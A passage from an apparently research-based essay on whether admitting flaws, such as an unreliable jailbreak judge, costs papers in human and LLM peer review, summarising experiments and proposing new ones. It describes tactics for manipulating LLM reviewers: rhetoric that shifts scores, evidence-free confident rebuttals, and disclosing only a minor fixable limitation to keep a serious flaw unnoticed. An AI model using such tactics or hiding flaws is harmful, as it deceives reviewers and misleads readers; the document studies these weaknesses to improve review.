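In both cases, the authors made a concession and the paper was published. The records don't show whether the reviewers would have been kinder or harsher if the authors had disclosed the problem initially.

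Researchers could use ICLR's public reviews to trace disputes over an attack success rate in the same way. They could find papers whose reviewers questioned the judge, then record whether the authors conceded the point, collected human labels or narrowed their claim, and whether ICLR accepted the paper. ICLR also publishes the reviews of rejected papers, so this study would avoid the main weakness of the medical one.

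### Ratings at machine-learning conferences

Kargaran and colleagues provide some evidence on how reviewers respond when authors answer criticism, though they did not look at limitation statements. They collected more than 74,000 reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025 and compared most of the ratings before and after the rebuttal. About 81% of ratings in 2024 and 75% in 2025 stayed the same, and about 1% fell in each year.

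Conceding a weakness in a rebuttal seldom seems to lower a rating. However, the reviewer has usually raised the weakness already, so the original rating may include the penalty for it. A concession could also prevent a rating from rising when it otherwise would have.

The researchers also had a language model label the strategies authors used in their rebuttals for a sample of 4,000 papers. Clarifications backed by evidence tended to go with higher ratings, and vague defences with unchanged ones. The reviewer's initial rating and the other reviewers' ratings were much better predictors than the rebuttal strategy. The study can't isolate the effect of admitting a flaw, partly because one of its categories, "bare agreement/disagreement", combines authors who accept a criticism with authors who reject it.

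It also gives some idea of which flaws reviewers are likely to find. The most common complaints about experiments were weak baselines, too few datasets, missing ablation tests (which remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes) and poor reproducibility. Authors who compare a best-of-50 attack with a single plain request therefore risk an objection to the baseline. Unreliable judges are not among the most common complaints, perhaps because reviewers often overlook them, because of the categories the researchers supplied, or because few ICLR papers rely on a judge.

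Checklist answers offer another indirect test of how reviewers treat stated limitations, because a "no" is a kind of admission. At NeurIPS 2019, papers whose authors answered "yes" to many items on the reproducibility checklist had higher acceptance rates. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) found that papers with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted at language-processing conferences.

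A penalty for honesty is only one possible explanation for this result. A "no" can also mean that the paper lacks something useful, such as a description of its data, and authors who can answer "yes" to everything may do more careful work. *Reproducibility in NLP* concludes that reviewers judged the contents of the papers and not the checklist answers.

A study that only correlates disclosure with ratings can't show whether reviewers penalize disclosure itself. Reviewers should give a lower rating to a paper whose judge misses half of the real successes, so a low rating for a paper that admits this isn't evidence of unfair treatment. The fear of being penalized for disclosure is justified only if the same paper would have been rated higher without it.

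### Trust in scientists who admit flaws

Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, tested how the public reacts when researchers criticise their own work and say they intend to reform their methods. In two studies with a total of 702 participants, people found these researchers more trustworthy and credible than researchers who did not correct themselves. In the second study, the difference came largely from the group that saw no self-criticism, which suggests that omitting self-criticism hurt researchers' ratings more than including it helped.

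Altenmüller and colleagues conclude that researchers' fear of damaging their reputation may be unfounded. That conclusion is reasonable for the public but may not apply to reviewers. A reviewer has the technical knowledge to use an admission against the paper, must compare it with competing submissions, and usually doesn't know who wrote it. An anonymous author gains little from seeming trustworthy as a person, although a candid paper might still lead reviewers to trust its other results more.

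Scientists may also misjudge how their colleagues will react. *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* describes an experiment to test this, in which participants read about a scientist whose finding failed to replicate and who either did or did not admit to being wrong. Some participants imagined that they were the scientist, and others that they were observers. Comparing their answers can show whether scientists expect more damage to their reputation than observers would inflict. The same approach would work for limitations, with some researchers predicting the rating of a paper that discloses a flaw and others reviewing it.

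### How to measure the penalty

An experiment could estimate all three terms of the inequality. Researchers would take a paper about a jailbreak and prepare three versions:

| Version | Flaw in the judge | What the paper tells reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | None | The judge's error rates, which are low |
| Disclosed | Misses half of the real successes | The error rates and the claim they affect |
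| Concealed | Misses half of the real successes | Nothing, though the appendix has enough data to work it out |

Each reviewer would see one version, chosen at random. The difference in average rating between the sound and disclosed versions would estimate *d* in rating points instead of acceptance rates. The share of reviewers who found the flaw in the concealed version would give the chance that a single reviewer finds it, from which researchers could calculate *q* for a panel. Estimating *c* would be harder, because reviewers who find a hidden flaw may be stricter than the rest.

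Comparing the disclosed and concealed versions would avoid that problem. If the disclosed version received higher ratings on average, authors would benefit from disclosing that flaw, whatever the separate values of *q* and *c*. Repeating the experiment with a minor flaw would test whether authors have the least incentive to disclose the most serious flaws.

Experiments like this are feasible. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) describes a randomised controlled experiment on whether conference reviewers stick too closely to their initial ratings. It also explains why the results of such experiments may not carry over to real conferences, where reviewers may know more about the subject and may be more reluctant to abandon their first position because other reviewers and the area chair can see what they write. An experiment on stated limitations would therefore be more convincing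 if it included the discussion between reviewers, when one reviewer's discovery of a hidden flaw can change everyone's rating.

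## How AI reviewers treat hedged and narrowed claims

Many of the reviewers that authors worry about now use large language models (LLMs). Researchers can easily show several versions of the same paper to an LLM reviewer (a model that writes or scores peer reviews), and some have done this with hedged and narrowed claims. But an author can hedge or narrow a claim without saying what is wrong with the evidence, so if LLM reviewers penalize either change, that doesn't show that they penalize limitation statements.

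### How much reviewing LLMs do

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, which received 24,661 submissions. Some reviewers were banned from using LLMs. Others could use them to understand papers and related work and to polish their own text, but not to assess a paper or draft a review.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM anyway. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% said they had used one, and 36.5% reported at least one use the policy did not allow. The most common uses were polishing text (73.8%) and understanding the paper (66.5%). Only 1,486 people answered, fewer than one in ten of the reviewers and area chairs, and some may not have wanted to admit breaking the rules.

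Detection software suggests heavier LLM use. It classed only 52.2% of reviews written under the ban as human-written, and 37.0% of those written under the permissive policy. However, such software often misclassifies human reviews polished by an LLM as LLM-written, so the true share is uncertain.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, cite an estimate by Emi (2025) that LLMs generated or heavily edited 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. They found that these reviews gave scores about one point higher on average. At ICML, by contrast, the choice of policy made almost no difference to average scores (3.31 and 3.32) or acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%).

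These results can both be right. The ICLR comparison is not randomised, so reviewers who rely on LLMs may be more lenient anyway. ICML randomised permission to use LLMs for limited help, not the use of LLMs to judge papers. An average near zero could also result from opposite effects cancelling out, such as boldly written papers gaining and cautious ones losing.

In the experiments below, an LLM writes the whole review and chooses the score, so the results apply most directly to reviewers who delegate their judgement to an LLM and to conferences that commission LLM reviews themselves. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI, another large AI conference, added one LLM-generated review to two human ones in the first round of its 2026 process.

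### Confident and cautious versions of the same paper

Macharla Vasu and colleagues took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected. They had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each, with instructions to keep every claim, number and citation and to add nothing. Six LLMs then reviewed the versions separately and rated them and the originals from 1 to 10.

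| LLM reviewer | Confident version rated higher | Cautious version rated higher | Average: original | Average: confident | Average: cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
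| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six models gave the higher rating to the confident version more often than to the cautious one, by a factor of 1.3 (Gemini) to 7.0 (Claude), and each difference was statistically significant. These ratios exclude ties, and three of the models gave both versions the same rating more than half the time.

Small differences in rating can still decide whether a paper is accepted. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues counted a rating of 5 or more as acceptance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers and only the cautious version of 2.8%. Its average rating is close to that threshold, so any rewriting could push some papers across it.

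The researchers also had each paper rewritten in the style of a native and a non-native English speaker, which gives a baseline for how often decisions change by chance. Claude accepted 7.5% of papers only in the native version and 8.5% only in the non-native one, so the changes nearly cancelled out. When the rewrites varied confidence instead, the changes were overwhelmingly in one direction. Gemma and Qwen almost never changed their decisions, but only because they rated nearly every paper well above the acceptance threshold.

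All six LLM reviewers gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, so they did not treat confidence merely as better writing. Choosing a model that agrees with human reviewers would not solve this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings of the original papers were closer to the human average than a typical human reviewer's were, yet it had the most one-sided preference for the confident versions.

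### A penalty for heavy hedging

The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. At those rates, a 6,000-word paper would have about 82 hedges in its cautious version and 9 in the original. The experiment therefore compares unusually hesitant writing with writing that is fairly close to normal.

All six models rated the cautious versions significantly below the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma rated the confident versions significantly above the originals, while Claude and Gemini rated them significantly below. These results point more towards a penalty for heavy hedging than towards the abstract's claim that LLM reviewers "systematically reward confident rhetoric".

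The originals are an imperfect baseline, because rewriting can change a rating regardless of style. Gemini rated the confident versions 0.55 points below the originals, a larger gap than the 0.22 points between the two rewrites. One possible cause is that the rewriting model had instructions to delete references to appendices, which could make a paper look less thorough.

It is also doubtful that the two versions always made the same claims. On AlignScore, an automated measure of factual consistency with the original, the cautious versions scored 0.895 and the other rewrites at least 0.963. When the researchers removed hedges and boosters (words that signal certainty, such as "clearly") before comparing the texts, the cautious score rose to 0.935 but was still the lowest, so the added hedges explain only part of the gap.

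Macharla Vasu and colleagues illustrate the rewrites with passages from their own paper, and some of these rewrites change the meaning. The original says they "evaluate" whether the content stayed the same, while the cautious version says they "attempt to assess" it. A reader could reasonably conclude that the attempt only partly succeeded. The confident version changes a requirement that a rewrite "should preserve" the content into a statement that it "preserves" it. If rewriting also changed the meaning of the 504 papers, some of the difference in ratings reflects different claims.

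A further test tried to separate hedges from boosters. For three of the reviewers, a program edited the rewrites using word lists and simple rules:

| Edit | GPT-5.5: higher / lower | Claude Sonnet 4.6: higher / lower | Gemini 3.5 Flash: higher / lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges added to the confident version | 7% / 23% | 6% / 39% | 26% / 40% |
| Boosters removed from the confident version | 14% / 15% | 14% / 23% | 28% / 31% |
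| Boosters added to the cautious version | 7% / 21% | 12% / 23% | 22% / 37% |

The table gives the share of papers whose rating was higher or lower after the edit. Adding hedges lowered the ratings from all three models, but so did adding boosters, which should have made the papers sound more confident. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the two edits had about the same effect. Inserting words by rule can produce clumsy or contradictory sentences, and the models may have been reacting to those. Only Claude's results clearly suggest a penalty for the hedges themselves.

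Even in this test, the hedged version had 7.0 hedges per 1,000 words, nearly five times the normal rate. A limitation statement adds far fewer. Two extra hedges in a 6,000-word paper would raise the rate from 1.5 to about 1.8. A sentence that reports a measured error, such as "the judge missed 10 of 50 real successes", needs no hedge. LLM reviewers might penalise such a sentence for admitting a weakness, but this experiment can't show whether they do, because the rewriting model wasn't allowed to add anything to the papers.

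### Bold wording can lower ratings too

Wang and colleagues ran a smaller test on 100 ICLR 2025 papers, 25 from each of four groups ranging from rejected papers to those chosen for talks. They rewrote the key claims in cautious, neutral and bold language and had two LLMs rate every version from 0 to 10. The table shows the average change in rating from the original, with 95% intervals.

| Wording of key claims | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-5.1 |
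|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −0.52 (−0.62 to −0.41) | −0.26 (−0.35 to −0.17) |
| Neutral | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.05) | −0.07 (−0.15 to 0.01) |
| Bold | −0.10 (−0.18 to −0.02) | −0.24 (−0.38 to −0.10) |

Both models rated the cautious versions lower. Wang and colleagues conclude that LLM reviewers have a distinct aversion to expressions of uncertainty, since the bold versions scored "nearly identical to the baseline". The bold versions did score close to the baseline with Gemini 2.5, but GPT-5.1 lowered its scores almost as much for bold wording as for cautious wording. The neutral rewrites had little effect, so rewriting alone does not explain the lower scores. GPT-5.1 may have penalised claims that sounded too strong for their evidence as well as claims that sounded too weak.

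Telling the models that a paper came from a lesser-known institution lowered its rating by an average of 0.72 points, nearly twice the 0.39-point average penalty for cautious wording.

### Narrower claims

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, tested something close to narrowing a claim. They selected 120 papers from ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote each paper in two opposite directions on six aspects of presentation. Five LLMs then reviewed 4,200 manuscripts, including the originals and versions from further rounds of rewriting.

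Three of the six aspects had the clearest effects on the overall rating:

| Aspect | Bolder version | More modest version |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Scope of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |

The narrower versions limited their claims to the settings the researchers had evaluated. For example, a claim about language models in general might become one about the five models tested. Narrowing the claims lowered the rating by 0.29 points on average, about twice as much as broadening them raised it. The share of reviews with a rating of 6 or more was 9 percentage points lower for the narrower versions than for the broader ones.

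The size of the penalty depended heavily on the reviewer. Averaged over both rewriting models and both sets of review instructions, narrower claims lowered the rating by 0.01 points with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, 0.21 with GPT-5 mini and 0.31 with Qwen 3.5 Flash. The published averages imply a drop of about 0.45 for the other two reviewers, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 5, taken together. Claude Sonnet 5 also rated rewritten papers about 0.2 points below the originals across all twelve kinds of rewrite, so a large part of its drop may have had nothing to do with scope.

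Bolder writing did not reliably raise ratings. Li and colleagues tested rewrites that were bolder in all six aspects at once. The average rating rose by 0.38 points when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, but by only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did.

### Stricter instructions

Li and colleagues found that stricter instructions did not reduce LLM reviewers' penalty for narrower claims. The strict instructions required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the models not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. With these instructions, the average rating of the rewritten papers fell from 6.30 to 4.93, but the penalty for narrower claims was 0.31 points, compared with 0.27 under the standard instructions.

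The models ranked the papers similarly under the two sets of instructions, with an average correlation of 0.86. But the effects of rewriting on individual papers had a correlation of only 0.08 between the two sets, so a paper that lost points under one was hardly more likely to lose them under the other. Random variation could easily produce this result, because most manuscripts had only one review from each model under each set of instructions. The low correlation still means that the average penalty is a poor guide to how rewriting will affect any particular paper.

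### Whether the penalty is unfair

Li and colleagues controlled content less tightly than Macharla Vasu and colleagues. They told the rewriting models to preserve the methods, values and findings, but let them change captions, tables and the presentation of results. Software checked only structural features such as citations, equations and code. A narrower version may therefore have differed from the original in other ways besides scope.

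A lower rating for a narrower claim can also be reasonable. Narrowing reduced the mark for contribution more than the other marks, and a finding about five models contributes less than an equally well-supported finding about all models. The penalty is unfair if the original claimed more than its evidence supported, because the narrower version is then more accurate and a good reviewer should rate it at least as highly.

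The study can't distinguish between these cases because nobody assessed whether each original claim matched its evidence. Experts could sort the papers by whether they overclaimed, and researchers could then compare the penalties in the two groups. Equal penalties would suggest that LLM reviewers respond to the breadth of a claim without checking whether the experiments justify it.

Human reviewers didn't see the rewritten papers in any of these three experiments, and they too may prefer confident, general claims. The results therefore can't show that authors who write modestly would do better if only humans reviewed their papers.

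### Steering a review with chosen limitations

In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected 500 ICLR 2024 papers that stated their limitations and measured how many of those limitations also appeared in the reviews. Reviews by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, were 4.5 times as consistent with the stated limitations as human reviews were. Three other models also repeated the stated limitations more than human reviewers did.

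In one of their examples, researchers who had proposed a method for training chat models wrote that their main metric was subject to the biases of a single judge, GPT-4. The LLM review listed reliance on this metric and GPT-4's possible bias as weaknesses. It also repeated the researchers' other admissions that they had not tested larger models, had mostly used fixed training settings, and could not fully explain why the method worked.

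Ye and colleagues explain how authors could exploit this. Suppose a paper has an unreliable judge and lacks results on one dataset. The authors mention only the missing dataset results in their limitations section, then run that experiment while they wait for the reviews. If the LLM reviewer repeats the limitation as a main weakness, the authors can answer it completely in their rebuttal, and the judge may never come up. The tactic is hard to detect or punish because every statement in the paper is true.

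The rebuttal may also help authors. Wang and colleagues gave LLM reviewers rebuttals that answered their criticisms confidently but contained no new evidence. Ratings rose by an average of 0.53 points, and none fell. Reporting a real experiment might raise them more, but the study did not test this.

Ye and colleagues compared existing limitations sections with reviews, but they did not plant a minor limitation or measure its effect on ratings. Their suggestion that this tactic would skew reviews towards acceptance is plausible but untested. A reviewer that copies limitations into its list of weaknesses could also give a lower rating because of them.

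The ratio of 4.5 is also hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues take it as a sign that LLMs lack independent critical thinking, but the models might have raised many of the same points even if the authors hadn't disclosed them. Human reviewers may have noticed the limitations and left them out because the authors had already admitted them. ACL Rolling Review tells its reviewers not to repeat such limitations. Having a model review the same paper without its limitations section would show how many of the points the model finds by itself.

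The risk of hiding a flaw depends partly on how well LLM reviewers find flaws on their own, and the evidence on this is mixed. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw, while GPT-4 could identify some such flaws. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite Dycke and Gurevych (2026), who found that LLM reviewers do not reliably detect faulty reasoning.

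Where authors state a limitation may also matter. Ye and colleagues gave three LLM review systems only the title, abstract and introduction of each paper. The average ratings were close to those for the full papers (5.76 and 5.82 in one system). This could mean that the later sections, where most authors put their limitations, have little effect on the ratings. But the ratings of individual papers could still differ greatly, and a system that gives almost every paper a middling rating would produce the same result. These models are also about two years old, so newer ones may behave differently.

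### Testing the limitation statement itself

None of the studies described here added a limitation statement to a paper or removed one, so they can't show whether LLM reviewers penalise a quantified caveat. An experiment could compare four versions of each paper:

| Version | Text added to the paper |
|---|---|
| Silent | None |
| Neutral | A passage of the same length that adds no limitation |
| Generic | A warning that automated judges may be imperfect |
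| Specific | A five-part limitation statement about the judge's errors |

The neutral version is needed because Ye and colleagues found that LLM reviewers tended to rate longer papers more favourably. Comparing the specific version with the neutral one would show the effect of the statement, and comparing it with the generic one would show whether detail helps or hurts.

Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Li and colleagues spent $29,166 on rewriting and reviewing and obtained 42,396 valid reviews, or about 69 cents per review. At that price, having five models each review four versions of 120 papers would take 2,400 reviews and cost around $1,650. Each model should review each version several times, because ratings of the same paper vary. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash review the same papers repeatedly, its ratings of a given paper had a standard deviation of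 1.24 points. Five reviews of each version from each model would raise the cost to about $8,000.

All four versions would have to show the judge's errors, for example in a table comparing its verdicts with human labels. Otherwise only the specific version would reveal the flaw, and a lower rating might be a fair response to new information about the study. With the table in every version, any difference in the ratings would come from the authors' decision to point the flaw out.
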